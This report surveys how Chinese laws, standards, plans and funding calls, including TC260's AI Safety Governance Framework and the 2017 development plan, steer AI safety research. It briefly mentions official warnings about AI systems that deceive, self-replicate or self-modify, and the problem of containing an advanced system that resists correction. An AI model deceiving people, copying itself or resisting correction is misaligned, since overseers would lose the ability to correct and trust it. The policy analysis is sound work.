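# Chinese government frameworks that set directions for AI safety research

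## Who steers AI safety research in China, and through which documents

AI safety research is the technical work of making AI systems reliable, hard to misuse and open to human correction. No single agency in China sets its agenda. Party and state bodies steer it through laws, standards, plans and guidance. The main official catalogue of AI risks, the AI Safety Governance Framework ("the framework"), has no legal force. TC260, the national committee on cybersecurity standards, first published the framework in September 2024 and revised it a year later. It released the current version, 3.0, on 14 September 2026 at the opening of the annual cybersecurity week, as Xinhua reported in *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026).

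Such guidance matters more because China still has no nationwide law on AI, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026). The government announced plans for one in June 2023. In a 2024 talk, Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise that works on AI safety, described two expert drafts that both had provisions relevant to the most advanced models (Ng, in *AI Policy in China*). On 3 November 2026, an official of the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, promised to speed up "basic, comprehensive" AI legislation.

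### The bodies and whom they answer to

The State Council, China's cabinet, issues the national plans. Two of its ministries matter most for AI safety research. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) runs industrial policy and helps set technical standards, while the Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) deals with research funding and innovation policy. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, a briefing from mid-2026, links each ministry to a vice premier above it. Zhang Guoqing oversees industry, and Ding Xuexiang oversees science and technology, partly through a Party commission that identifies successful local policy experiments and spreads them with MOST's help.

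The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the lead regulator of the internet, data and AI, is outside this cabinet system. CAC is the public name of the office of the Communist Party's Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, which Xi Jinping chaired in 2018. Sources differ on whom CAC reports to. China Media Project, a research group that follows Chinese media policy, puts it directly under the Party's propaganda department. DigiChina's *Behind the Facade of China’s Cyber Super-Regulator* (2022) relies on a State Council notice of March 2018 that lists CAC among the institutions directly under the Party's Central Committee. The notice is better evidence for CAC's formal position, but CAC is also tied to the propaganda department through its director, Zhuang Rongwen, who is a deputy head of that department. CAC's predecessor was set up in 2011 to manage online content, and CAC's work on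 AI grew out of that role.

TC260 writes standards for cybersecurity and, increasingly, for AI. The state standards administration approved its creation in 2002, but the Party's cyberspace office (also known as CAC) guides its work. According to Hong Yanqing (洪延青, 2023), in *内地数据安全和个人信息保护新发展*, its chair at the time came from CAC, and its vice-chairs came from CAC, MIIT, the police ministry, the cryptography administration and a security testing centre. None came from MOST. This leadership probably helps explain why TC260 approaches AI largely as an extension of cybersecurity.

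Researchers can take part in setting standards through the working group on AI security that TC260 set up in spring 2026. Its 89 member organisations include the Chinese arms of Microsoft and Siemens. Its chair, Zhou Bowen, directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, one of the country's main centres of safety research. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standard-setting, reports these details in *SAC/TC260 First Standards Week of 2026* (2026).

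CNCERT-CC, the national emergency response centre for computer networks, detects cyberattacks, coordinates the response and runs a national database of software vulnerabilities. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) places it under CAC, whereas Cyber Policy Portal's *National Computer Network Emergency Response Technical Team/Coordination Center of China (CNCERT/CC)* describes it as a non-governmental, non-profit centre. Both can be true, since a legally non-profit body can still take direction from a regulator. CNCERT-CC helped develop version 2.0 of the framework (Jiang, 2025, *New AI safety governance framework unveiled*). The official notice for version 3.0 names two other participants, the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies and CAC's data and technology centre.

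On the industry side, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under MIIT, publishes guidance for companies, such as *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026). It also provides the secretariat of the AI Industry Alliance of China (AIIA) and belongs to the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network of institutions that represents Chinese AI safety work abroad.

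Asia Society calls the overall problem an "expertise-authority gap". The institutes that know how to test advanced models cannot give orders, and few people at the agencies with that power are able to test a model. No body has both the task of assessing the most capable models and the authority to act on the result.

### Documents ranked by legal force

| Type | Who issues it | Legal force on a company | Example |
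|---|---|---|---|
| Law | The national legislature | Binding | Cybersecurity Law, as amended from 1 January 2026 |
| Regulation | State Council, ministries, CAC | Binding | Interim Measures on generative AI services, 2023 |
| Mandatory standard (GB) | State standards authorities | Binding | Labelling of AI-generated content, 2025 |
| Recommended standard (GB/T) | State standards authorities | Voluntary on paper | GB/T 45654-2025, on the safety of generative AI services |
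| Plan | Mostly the State Council | None directly; it directs ministries and local governments | New Generation AI Development Plan, 2017 |
| Framework | TC260 | None | AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 |
| Pledge | Companies and industry bodies | None | AIIA's AI Safety Commitments, December 2024 |

The amended Cybersecurity Law ranks highest and now contains provisions on AI ethics standards, risk monitoring and safety assessments, according to *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026). The Interim Measures rank below it. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) describes them as China's first comprehensive rules for generative AI that serves the public. Among national standards, GB standards are mandatory and GB/T standards are recommended. Of the four main generative AI standards that took effect in 2025, one is mandatory and three are recommended, according to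 *TC260 National AI Standards* (2026), a guide by the compliance firm Tech Jacks Solutions. More mandatory standards may follow, because CAC has proposed one on AI agents and TC260 is working on another for human-like chatbots.

In several cases, a document's legal rank is a poor guide to its practical weight. For example, DigiChina found it unclear whether CAC's own rules count as binding departmental rules in the strict sense, because CAC is formally a Party body. But few companies would want to challenge them, given that CAC fined the ride-hailing company DiDi US$1.2 billion in 2022 and withheld the full decision on national security grounds.

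In practice, meeting recommended standards can also be a condition of entering the market. A company generally has to file a generative AI service with CAC before offering it to the Chinese public, and China Media Project reports that it must meet CAC's standards for the filing to succeed. The filing requirement does not apply in the same way to a university laboratory that never launches a product.

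Plans, by contrast, have little legal force but considerable political weight. The same is true of resolutions of the Party's Central Committee, which the table does not include. In July 2024, one such resolution proposed oversight systems to ensure AI safety. Ng called it one of the strongest public signals of concern among China's top leaders.

Some documents at the lower end of the ranking can move towards a higher level. TC260's secretariat publishes "practice guides", which offer advice on applying standards but are not standards themselves. CNCERT-CC, several ministries' data centres, Alibaba Cloud and Huawei helped draft TC260's *网络安全标准实践指南* (2026), a draft guide on the safe use of AI. Within weeks of issuing another draft guide, on internet-connected cameras, in March 2026, TC260 was discussing a proposal for a national standard based on it. *《中国人工智能安全承诺框架》发布* (Wang Miao, 汪淼, 2025)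 reports that in July 2025 CAICT and its partners presented an expanded version of the AIIA pledge, which added the prevention of risks from the most advanced AI, and that CAICT said it would follow up with disclosure and testing.

### How a non-binding text can steer research

A non-binding framework can still influence what researchers work on through standards, demand for tests, research funding and companies' expectations of the regulator. The evidence is stronger for some of these routes than for others.

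The route through standards is the best documented. In January 2025, four months after version 1.0 of the framework, TC260 published a draft map of the standards needed to put the framework into practice. SESEC noted at the time that the map matched standards to the framework's risk categories, such as flaws in models and in data. Ten days after version 2.0 came out, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a standard for grading AI risks. Such work creates research questions, because someone has to work out how to define the problem, how to measure it and, often, what the pass mark should be. In China, the institutes, universities and companies that helped write the framework frequently do this work too.

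Standards then create demand for tests. GB/T 45654-2025 requires every provider to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, covering every language and type of content its service offers, and to update it at least once a month. China Media Project found sample questions on sale as a supplement to the standard, produced partly by a body that had a key role in drafting it. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* takes the standard's numerical thresholds as a sign that regulators are willing to impose safety standards based on capabilities. This reads a little too much into the thresholds. They show that regulators will set numerical requirements, but the list of risks behind the question bank starts with political content, and a model can pass such a test without anyone learning whether it could help to build a weapon.

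In an earlier document, from February 2024, TC260 advised developers to pay attention to deception, self-replication and self-modification by AI systems, and to misuse in cyberattacks or for biological and chemical weapons. It gave no concrete testing requirements for any of these risks, and when it began to turn the document into a national standard that May, the first draft did not specify them, according to Ng.

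Funding is the route with the least evidence. TC260 has no research money, so a framework could affect funding only if MOST or another funder used its topics in a call for proposals. This is plausible, particularly where the same scientists advise both TC260 and the funder. But a call that shares a topic with the framework would not prove the link, because both could follow from the same State Council plan or Party directive.

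Finally, companies read the framework for hints about what a regulator will check. In a television interview reproduced in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), Wen Yuheng, an AI law scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, said that the framework is not mandatory but that regulators can use it as a ruler to measure companies. Binding rules already require developers to assess the safety of their own services, and by Ng's account those assessments largely followed TC260's document of February 2024. Ng pointed out that regulators could add a question about biological weapons to the same procedure if they became worried about the risk. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* similarly describes the yearly updates as a way for CAC to keep its influence over AI policy through TC260's technical work.

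### What *anquan* means

All these documents use the Chinese word *anquan* (安全), which covers both safety, meaning the absence of accidental harm, and security, meaning protection against attack or threats to the state. English translations therefore vary. TC260's official English title is "AI Safety Governance Framework", but SESEC has called the same document the "AI Security Governance Framework", and the English version of the AIIA pledge uses both words.

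Three cases show how much the word takes in:

- A robot in an operating theatre acts on a "hallucination", a false output that its model has made up, and injures the patient. This is a safety problem.
- An attacker exploits a flaw in a chip or computing platform to steal a model's weights, the numbers that store what it learned in training. This is a security problem.
- A chatbot gives an answer that the authorities regard as "undermining national unity". This is a problem of political content.

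TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) lists the first two as *anquan* risks, along with foreign export controls that cut off the supply of chips. The third comes from GB/T 45654-2025, whose list of 31 *anquan* risks begins with violations of "core socialist values". To see what this means in practice, China Media Project asked three Chinese chatbots, in English, to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. The models from DeepSeek and Zhipu named none and described the government's work to protect ethnic cultures. Alibaba's model recommended some, but added government-sponsored initiatives and talk of national unity.

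Foreign observers disagree about how far the meaning of the Chinese term for AI safety has shifted. Alex Colville of China Media Project warns against believing that China and the West now mean the same thing by AI safety, and names Matt Sheehan as someone who thinks the Chinese term has begun to include existential risks. Their positions are closer than this suggests, because Sheehan and Singer also write that control of politically sensitive content has been the core driver of China's binding AI rules, and expect that to continue. The term now covers new dangers as well as the old ones. Anyone counting Chinese "AI safety" standards or projects therefore has to check what problem each one addresses, or they will count censorship tools together with work on keeping AI under human control.

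### Technical terms

The official texts share much of their technical vocabulary with AI research elsewhere:

- Alignment is the work of making a model's behaviour follow the goals and limits that people intend for it.
- Interpretability is the degree to which people can understand how a model arrives at its outputs, and the research that tries to improve this.
- Robustness is a system's ability to keep working properly in unfamiliar conditions or under deliberate interference.
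- Red-teaming is testing in which people, or other AI systems, deliberately try to make a model misbehave.
- A safety evaluation is a structured test of the harm a model could do and of how well its safeguards hold.
- An AI agent is a system that plans and carries out tasks with software tools, where a simple chatbot only answers questions.
- An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify.

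The terms "open-source" and "alignment" need some care in Chinese documents. TC260 calls models "open-source" where "open-weight" would often be more precise, and it warns that users can remove or weaken these models' safeguards. "Alignment" can have a political meaning. Version 3.0 warns that false or biased training data can disturb a model's "value alignment" and even lead it to produce illegal information, which in China includes banned political speech.

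## Controllable AI in the 2017 national plan and its 2025 targets

In July 2017 the State Council issued the New Generation AI Development Plan, which aimed to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Most of the plan is about research, industry and public services, but it also set a safety target for 2025 and called for the "safe, reliable, and controllable" development of AI, a phrase Xi Jinping was still using eight years later.

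### The three stages

| Year | General aim | Core AI industry | Related industries | Law and safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Keep pace with the world's advanced level | Over 150 billion yuan | Over 1 trillion yuan | First ethical norms, policies and regulations in some areas |
| 2025 | Lead the world in some technologies | Over 400 billion yuan | Over 5 trillion yuan | First laws, ethical norms and policies; a capability to assess and control AI security |
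| 2030 | Lead the world overall | Over 1 trillion yuan | Over 10 trillion yuan | More complete laws, ethical norms and policies |

The plan does not define "core" or "related" industries, so totals for the same year could differ quite a lot depending on who calculates them. The capability to assess and control AI security appears only in the 2025 row. The 2030 row includes more law and policy, but no further goal for testing or control.

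In Creemers, Triolo and colleagues' *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (2017), Rogier Creemers of the Leiden Asia Centre, one of the plan's translators, contrasted it with the American moon landing, which had one clear goal. He thought the plan was closer to a wish list, with little on how to reach its goals except by spending money, and suspected that some phrases were there only to placate parts of the bureaucracy. This is a reason not to read too much into any single safety phrase. Creemers did, however, expect considerable resources to follow.

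In the same analysis, Paul Triolo and Graham Webster saw the Ministry of Science and Technology, which was losing influence, as the force behind the plan. The plan put its implementation office inside that ministry and gave the job of promoting AI law to a leadership group on science reform, which sometimes competed with the group above CAC. But CAC later took the lead on the main binding rules for AI, so the bodies that did most to meet the safety target were largely not the ones that had pushed for the plan.

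### Provisions that ask for safety research

The plan calls for safety research in several places, under different names. The table below follows the State Council's Chinese text where it differs from *Full Translation* (2017), DigiChina's English version by four China specialists.

| Part of the plan | Research or technical work it asks for |
|---|---|
| Basic theory | AI that people can interpret and that copes with new situations; learning methods that protect privacy; decisions under uncertainty; systems with a "human in the loop"; basic questions of AI law and ethics |
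| Shared platforms | Methods, standard data and tools for testing the security of AI algorithms and platforms |
| Robots and infrastructure | Safety standards for robots; secure network designs; protection of data and privacy |
| Flagship science project | Forecasts of AI's development; study of its social and economic effects and of possible responses |
| Law and liability | Civil and criminal responsibility, privacy, property and information security; a system of traceability and accountability; safety rules for self-driving vehicles and service robots |
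| Behaviour and ethics | The "behaviour science" and ethics of AI; a layered structure for ethical judgement; an ethical framework for people working with machines; a code of conduct for developers; assessment of harms and benefits; solutions for emergencies |
| International cooperation | "Robot alienation" and safety supervision |
| Standards | Technical standards for cybersecurity and privacy, with traceability as a guiding principle |
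| Security monitoring | Effects on national security and state secrets; an early-warning mechanism; forecasting and tracking of AI technology; protection of AI products against cyberattack |
| Evaluation | Tests and indicators for complexity, risk, uncertainty, interpretability and economic impact; a test platform that works across fields; security certification |
| Employment | Changes in jobs and in the skills that workers need |

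The plan combines traceability and accountability with supervision at two levels. Designers answer for the design, and regulators monitor the system in use. If a self-driving car hits someone, investigators need a record of what the system detected and did, and the law has to settle whether the designer, the operator or someone else is responsible. This creates a need for research on reliable logs and on ways to explain a model's decisions.

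The plan does not define "behaviour science". The phrase could cover the systematic study of how AI systems act, which is now a large part of safety research, but it appears next to ethics, and the plan gives no example of an experiment.

"Robot alienation" (机器人异化) is the most puzzling item. The word for alienation usually refers to Marx's theory, but in a comment on fortyeridania's LessWrong post *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (2017), the computer engineer Wei Dai guessed that the drafters meant robots that develop alien values. That would make this an early official reference to misalignment. Another reader passed on a friend's suggestion that it meant the alienation of workers who lose their jobs to robots. Wei Dai found few other uses of the phrase, and there is little evidence for either reading.

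Wei Dai also objected to DigiChina's translation of *anquan* as "security" throughout the plan's section on supervision and evaluation, and retranslated the section. Wei Dai's version calls for an "AI safety supervision and evaluation system" and for safety certification, but keeps "national security" and "cybersecurity". The retranslation is convincing because the passage also covers uncertainty and interpretability. It makes the plan look more concerned with accidents than DigiChina's version does.

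The placement of these provisions in the plan is a better guide to their priority than their number. The flagship project's research topics included big data, swarm intelligence (many people or machines solving problems together) and the control of autonomous systems, but the only topics that resemble safety research were forecasting and the study of social effects. Most of the other safety provisions are in a later chapter on "guarantee measures", which sets no budget and names no research team. In 2017, then, safety research was mainly a supporting condition for AI development. Whether later state plans and funding programmes changed that requires separate evidence.

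### What "controllable" means

Forms of the phrase occur three times in the Chinese text, and none comes with a definition:

- The opening chapter calls for the "safe, reliable, and controllable development of AI", after a warning about effects on jobs, law, social ethics, privacy and international relations.
- The chapter on overall requirements says that China should lead in theory and technology while keeping applications "secure and controllable".
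- The section on supervision says that regulation should keep AI's development within a "secure and controllable" range.

In each case, the plan calls for the development of AI or its applications to be controllable. It never says directly that people must be able to stop or correct an individual AI system. In the plan, "safe, reliable and controllable" means roughly that AI should work dependably and that its growth and effects should stay within limits that the state can enforce. Soon afterwards, an expert group's principles, in DigiChina's *Translation* (2019), applied the phrase to AI itself.

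Chinese policy also uses "controllable" in three more specific senses, which call for different research.

One sense of "controllable", older than the plan, is ownership, or at least independence from foreign suppliers. The China Project's *China and the Eight Guardian Warriors of American tech* (2017) traces it to a debate about American equipment in Chinese networks, which grew after Edward Snowden's leaks about US surveillance in 2013. In 2014, new rules for banks required some of their hardware and software to be under Chinese intellectual property rights and to have a "controllable" supply chain. Suppliers also had to deposit their source code with the banking regulator. The government suspended the rules after the United States objected, but in February 2017, five months before the AI plan, CAC proposed security reviews of IT products with "security and controllability" as the basic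 test.

The Standardization Administration of China's *Controllability Evaluation Index for Security of Information Technology Products* (September 2018), a national standard, defined this sense more neutrally. It bases controllability on users' rights to control their own data, to control their own products without remote interference from the supplier, and to choose products without a supplier exploiting their dependence, for example by cutting off supply or forcing updates. The definition does not mention the supplier's nationality, and it does not concern whether an AI system follows its operator's intentions.

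"Controllable" can also mean that an operator can supervise the system, which requires people to see what it is doing, understand it well enough to notice a problem, and intervene in time. The plan's provisions on interpretability, emergencies and human-machine collaboration support this sense, but the plan does not tie them to that word. Ethical norms issued by a state AI governance committee in 2021 made the connection closer by including "controllability and trustworthiness" among their six basic requirements, according to *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released*, a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. By 2025 some Chinese experts had gone further. Commenting in China Daily on version 2.0 of the framework, the cybersecurity scholar Hong Yanqing linked "safe, reliable and controllable" to keeping AI firmly under human control and guarding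 against runaway risks to human survival.

The plan's text best supports a third sense of "controllable", that the state can manage AI's social effects. The sentence about the "secure and controllable" range lists the effects to watch as those on employment in the near term and on social ethics in the long term. The plan also presents AI as a means of managing society. It predicts that AI will promptly detect changes in the thinking and psychology of groups, and calls this role irreplaceable for social stability. The Party leadership seems to have kept this view. The translators of Xinhua's *At the 23rd Collective Study Session of the Chinese Communist Party* (2025) concluded that Xi saw AI more as a help than as a threat to the Party's control of the internet.

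Xi used two of these senses in a single speech in April 2025. Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025) reports that he called for "autonomously controllable" (自主可控) AI hardware and software, meaning chips and basic software that China could make for itself. Later in the speech, he called for laws, risk warnings and emergency response to ensure the "safety, reliability, and controllability of AI". A project on "controllable AI" could therefore involve building a domestic chip or interrupting a misbehaving agent. Success in one does little for the other, because a model that runs entirely on Chinese chips can still fail to follow its operator's instructions.

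### Did China meet the safety target for 2025?

The target is the "initial establishment" of laws and regulations, ethical norms and a policy system, and the formation of "AI security assessment and control capabilities". A first set of rules is enough to count as "initial" (初步) establishment. The word for "control" here is *guankong* (管控), not *kekong* (可控), "controllable". *Guankong* combines managing with controlling and usually describes what an authority does.

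| Item | Position at the end of 2025 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Laws and regulations | Binding rules on generative AI, but no general AI law | Met |
| Ethical norms | National principles (2019) and norms (2021) | Met on paper |
| Policy system | Many plans, frameworks and pledges | Too vague to score |
| Capability to assess AI security | Required assessments of public services, but no set tests for the most dangerous abilities | Partly met |
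| Capability to control AI security | Strong powers over companies, but no stated measure of control over AI systems | Too vague to score |

The plan's 2025 target was for an "initial" set of laws, and the generative AI rules of 2023 and the labelling standard of 2025 are enough to count as one. The legislature's standing committee adopted amendments to the Cybersecurity Law on 28 October 2025, according to the National People's Congress's *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2025), but they took effect one day after the target year ended, too late to count. China still had no general AI law, but the plan had not specifically asked for one.

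Ethical norms were the easiest target to meet. *Ethical Principles and Governance Technology Development of AI in China* (Wu, Huang and Gong, 2020) surveyed guidelines already issued by government, research organisations and companies, along with projects to develop technology for governing AI. The norms of 2021 added 18 specific requirements for managing, developing, supplying and using AI. But *ITOW*, a note from the China Aerospace Studies Institute, a US Air Force research body, points out that the norms do not specify how they will be enforced. The right score is "met on paper", because the target required only that norms exist.

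China could not have failed to meet the plan's "policy system" target, because the plan does not say which policies the system needs or what would make them a system, and Chinese bodies had issued many kinds of policies by 2025.

China had made uneven progress on assessment. Companies must assess their generative AI services, which gives the country a working ability to check for at least unlawful content and ordinary product faults. That ability is much weaker for the severe risks of advanced models, which TC260 warned about in February 2024 without setting concrete tests. Some laboratories tested for these risks voluntarily, but their efforts did not amount to a national system.

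Xi's April 2025 speech supports the middling score. With eight months left to meet the 2025 targets, Xi was still asking officials to build systems for technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. Monitoring and early warning were already goals in the 2017 plan, in almost the same terms. The speech suggests that the leadership saw the work as unfinished. It does not prove that nothing existed, because Chinese leaders often call for more of something already under way.

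Whether China met the target for control depends on what the target meant. If it meant power over companies and their products, China had clearly met it, given the CAC's powers over market entry and fines. If it meant the technical ability to contain an advanced system that resists correction, the plan includes no test for this, and no public record from 2025 shows that any Chinese agency had this ability. The word *guankong* fits the administrative reading better, and the drafters probably intended that reading. A target with that meaning would have little to do with the problem that researchers elsewhere call AI control.

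### What the plan did not foresee about general-purpose models

The plan does not mention large pre-trained models, which learn from huge amounts of data and can then do many different tasks. This is hardly surprising, since Google researchers had published the transformer, the design behind most of today's language models, only in June 2017. The plan lists natural language processing as one of eight key technologies, with an emphasis on grammar, concepts and meaning. The drafters expected that advanced machine learning, brain-inspired computing or quantum computing might bring a paradigm shift.

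The 2017 plan called for breakthroughs in learning without labelled data and for models with language understanding at their core. It also expressed hope for combined human-machine systems that would approach or exceed human intelligence. The Chinese term now used for artificial general intelligence, 通用人工智能, appears once, in a list of basic theories. DigiChina translates it there as "common AI", and the phrase may only mean mathematical models that apply to many kinds of AI. By 2025, an article in Huanqiu was crediting large models with opening a new stage of AI through pre-training, fine-tuning and learning from human feedback, none of which the 2017 plan names.

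The omission affected how the plan approached safety. It singled out self-driving vehicles and service robots for early safety rules. Setting rules for particular applications works well when a system has one main job, because testers can, for example, list the situations a car will meet and check how it responds. A general-purpose model can tutor a child, write software or help someone plan a cyberattack, and its developer cannot predict every use before release, so testers cannot list every situation in advance. They also have to find out what the model can do, including things nobody designed it to do.

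The plan also covers misuse much less than later documents do. It proposes penalties for abusing data, violating privacy and acting against public morals, and calls for protecting AI products from hackers. It does not address the risk that AI products might carry out hacking or help amateurs make weapons.

The same is true of open release. "Open-source and open" is one of the plan's four basic principles, and the plan presents sharing as a way to speed up innovation. That view was reasonable for small image-recognition programs, but the developer of a capable open-weight model cannot take back copies that other people have downloaded. The plan's system for holding designers accountable and supervising products in use assumes that someone identifiable is still in charge of the product.

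## State plans and research funding since 2017

Since the 2017 plan, central documents have mentioned AI safety more often, but mostly in instructions for officials to supervise AI. Requests for safety research are rarer and very short, and none of the main plans specifies an amount of funding for it. The funding calls do specify amounts, but the most relevant public call of 2026 includes work on fusion devices and aerospace engines under the heading of interpretable AI.

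### Supervision and research in the plans

| Document | What it asks officials to do about AI risk | What safety research it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| 14th Five-Year Plan, 2021–2025 | No separate system for AI safety | Faster innovation in AI safety technology |
| Third Plenum resolution, July 2024 | Set up a system for supervising AI safety | None |
| Global AI Governance Action Plan, July 2025 | Assess risks, build testing systems, share information on threats | More research and development, and AI that is more interpretable, transparent and safe |
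| AI Plus initiative, August 2025 | Monitor the technology, warn of risks, respond to emergencies | Stronger safety in models, data and applications, but no research programme |
| 15th Five-Year Plan, 2026–2030 | Manage risks over an AI system's whole life cycle | Interpretable algorithms; data governance and safety technology |

Concordia AI's *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) says in a heading that AI safety has entered a five-year plan for the first time, but later mentions the clause in the 14th Plan. That clause was in a passage on cybersecurity, so the drafters may have been thinking of products that protect AI systems from hackers, or of AI that helps catch hackers. It still called for developing technology, which the Third Plenum resolution of the Party's Central Committee did not. The resolution put AI safety in a paragraph on public safety, after food, medicines and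 biosecurity, and its instruction was for regulators.

In April 2025 the Politburo held its first meeting dedicated to AI since 2018, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #20*. Xi called there for monitoring, early warning and emergency response. The AI Plus initiative later repeated these requests, as did the 15th Five-Year Plan in almost the same words. Officials had clearly adopted Xi's wording, but it concerns managing risks and includes no research questions for scientists.

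The Global AI Governance Action Plan, which China announced in Shanghai on 26 July 2025, contains the most direct call for research (China Media Project, *How China Sees AI Safety*, 2025). It is a diplomatic proposal addressed to all countries and assigns no task to any Chinese ministry. Chinese laboratories could cite it in grant applications, but it is not itself a source of funding. On the sidelines of the conference where the plan was announced, Chinese and foreign scientists signed a "Shanghai Consensus" that called for red lines and for research on AI that is safe by design. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* reports both the announcement and the signing.

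A month later the State Council published the AI Plus initiative, a plan to spread AI through as much of the economy and public life as possible. It sets targets for the adoption rate of new smart devices, AI agents and similar applications to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030, but does not explain how to calculate the rate. It also warns of opaque models, hallucinations and algorithmic discrimination, but sets no comparable target for reducing them.

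Local governments have copied this imbalance. The Chongqing Municipal People's Government's *重庆市“十五五”人工智能发展规划（2026—2030年）* (2026), the city's five-year plan for AI, repeats the 90% target and adds a target of 250 billion yuan for the core AI industry. Its only safety target is that the governance system and regulatory framework be "basically" complete by 2030, which officials can declare met more easily than the two numerical targets.

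### The 15th Five-Year Plan

The national legislature approved the 15th Five-Year Plan in March 2026. Most of its provisions on AI safety are in a chapter on regulation, which calls for algorithm registration, transparency rules, safety assessments and stricter or lighter management for different uses. Concordia AI points out that the plan's only concrete examples of harm are data abuse, deepfakes and privacy breaches, and considers this general approach sensible for a five-year plan.

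The National People's Congress's *China 15th Five Year Plan* (2026) gives its instruction to researchers in a separate box on frontier technology. In the official Chinese text, the box first calls for AI chips, basic software and new model architectures. It then calls for deeper research on algorithms that are "interpretable" and capable of making decisions, and for more research on and use of AI data governance and safety technology (人工智能数据治理和安全技术研究应用, where 安全 can mean "safety" or "security").

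This last phrase is ambiguous. It could mean research on both AI data governance and AI safety technology, or only research on technology for governing and securing AI data. The English translation in Euclera's *15th Five Year Plan*, "AI data governance and security", does not resolve the ambiguity. On the narrower reading, the box covers problems such as data leaks, but not whether a model does what people intend. The broader reading seems more likely, because the 14th Plan had already used "AI safety technology" as a separate phrase. Even on that reading, the country's main planning document gives safety research only half a sentence.

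Another chapter calls for a system to evaluate what models can do. The passage is about improving models, but the methods overlap with safety testing. For example, testing whether a model can write working attack code measures both its capability and the risk it poses. A safety team could reasonably cite the passage to support a safety testing project, although the plan does not call for one.

Some of the plan's other references to AI and *anquan* are about using AI to provide security, not about making AI safe. The Star's *China's five-year plan emphasises 'orderly' AI development amid global tech volatility* (2026) quotes a line from the draft on using AI in "security governance" to improve early warning, command and immediate response. The final text keeps that line and also proposes a security system in which people, "digital humans" and intelligent robots work together.

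The annual reports released with the plan follow the same pattern. In 2025 the National Development and Reform Commission called for "integrating safety and ethics into AI R&D and applications". In 2026 it called for a framework to prevent and control AI safety risks. Concordia AI considers the new wording slightly more specific, which is true for regulators, but it no longer mentions research and development. Ministers' remarks to the press showed a similar split between safety and research. The industry minister particularly emphasized safety and said that AI must remain under people's control, while the science minister briefly listed AI among the frontier technologies that need stronger research.

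By spring 2024, Chinese experts were discussing a minimum level of funding for AI safety research. None of these plans adopted one.

### The science foundation's calls

The National Natural Science Foundation of China (NSFC) is the country's main funder of basic research. CGTN (2026) puts its science fund's budget for 2026 at 41.86 billion yuan, and Yicai Global (2026) reports that it will support nearly 70,000 projects that year. That is an average of about 600,000 yuan per project, though this figure is rough because part of a year's budget may go to projects from earlier years.

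Judging by titles, the foundation's most promising call for safety research is the major research plan on "interpretable and generalizable" next-generation AI methods. NYU Shanghai's *2026 NSFC Major Research Plan* (2026), a summary dated 30 January for the university's researchers, lists it with 16 other programmes. One of these, on intelligent software, also includes some topics close to AI safety.

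| Programme and type of project | Planned number and direct funding | Duration | Closest topic to AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretable AI, key projects | About 5, at about 2 million yuan each | 3 years | None clearly related |
| Interpretable AI, integrated projects | About 4, at 3–5 million yuan each | 3 years | A theory of the dynamics of deep neural networks |
| Intelligent software, small projects | About 25, at about 600,000 yuan each | 3 years | Mathematical and behavioural-science foundations of intelligent software |
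| Intelligent software, key projects | About 12, at about 2.8 million yuan each | 4 years | Formal verification of systems that combine neural networks with symbolic logic |

The foundation therefore planned to award 22–30 million yuan through the interpretable AI programme in this round, less than 0.1 per cent of its budget for a single year. The projects will spend the money over three years, from January 2027 to the end of 2029.

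Most of the money will probably go to AI for science and engineering. The topics include the design of stellarators (a type of fusion device), quantum physics, models for diagnosing disease from tissue samples, and aerospace engines. The University of Marburg's *China’s AI Priorities Reflected in Latest Science Funding Call* (2026) likewise found that a recent NSFC call centred on using AI for scientific discovery and offered fairly modest sums per project.

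The call uses "interpretable" in a different sense from the usual one in safety research. One topic concerns neural networks with built-in geometric symmetries. Such a network can predict the same energy for a molecule whatever the molecule's orientation. This makes the model easier to understand and more reliable in chemistry, but it would not help explain why a chatbot had lied to a user. The topic on the dynamics of deep networks is more relevant to safety, because a theory of how networks learn could help researchers predict when a model will pick up unwanted behaviour. But the call pairs this topic with the design of new architectures, so an applicant could meet its terms with work aimed at better performance.

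Formal verification, the most recognisable safety technique in the table, means proving mathematically that a program meets a written specification, such as a rule that a robot arm never moves while someone is within reach. Nobody can write a full specification of good behaviour for a large neural network, let alone prove that the model meets it. The call partly avoids this problem by focusing on systems that include explicit logic.

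If the foundation supported one project on each of these two topics, the two projects would together receive about 6–8 million yuan (roughly US$1 million). Neither programme's list of topics mentions alignment, the safety of AI agents or tests for dangerous abilities. The software programme does include a topic on agents, but it is about building them.

These calls show which problems the NSFC chose to single out, but they do not cover all of its spending on AI safety. Researchers propose most of its projects themselves, and a professor who wants to study deception in language models can apply for an ordinary grant without a call on that subject.

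### The national AI programme

The other main source of public money is the National Science and Technology Major Program on next-generation AI, which has its own programme office. It opened its first round for 2026 on or shortly before 17 June, when NYU Shanghai announced the round to its researchers in another notice, *2026 National Science and Technology Major Program on “Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence”* (2026). Applications closed on 16 July.

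The programme's office has a lot of influence over research because each project must cover every evaluation indicator that the programme guide lists for it. If the guide asks for an agent that completes a certain share of tasks but sets no limit on harmful actions, a team has little reason to spend money on preventing them. Adding a limit would require every applicant to work on the problem, so a single line in a guide could do more for safety research than several paragraphs in a five-year plan.

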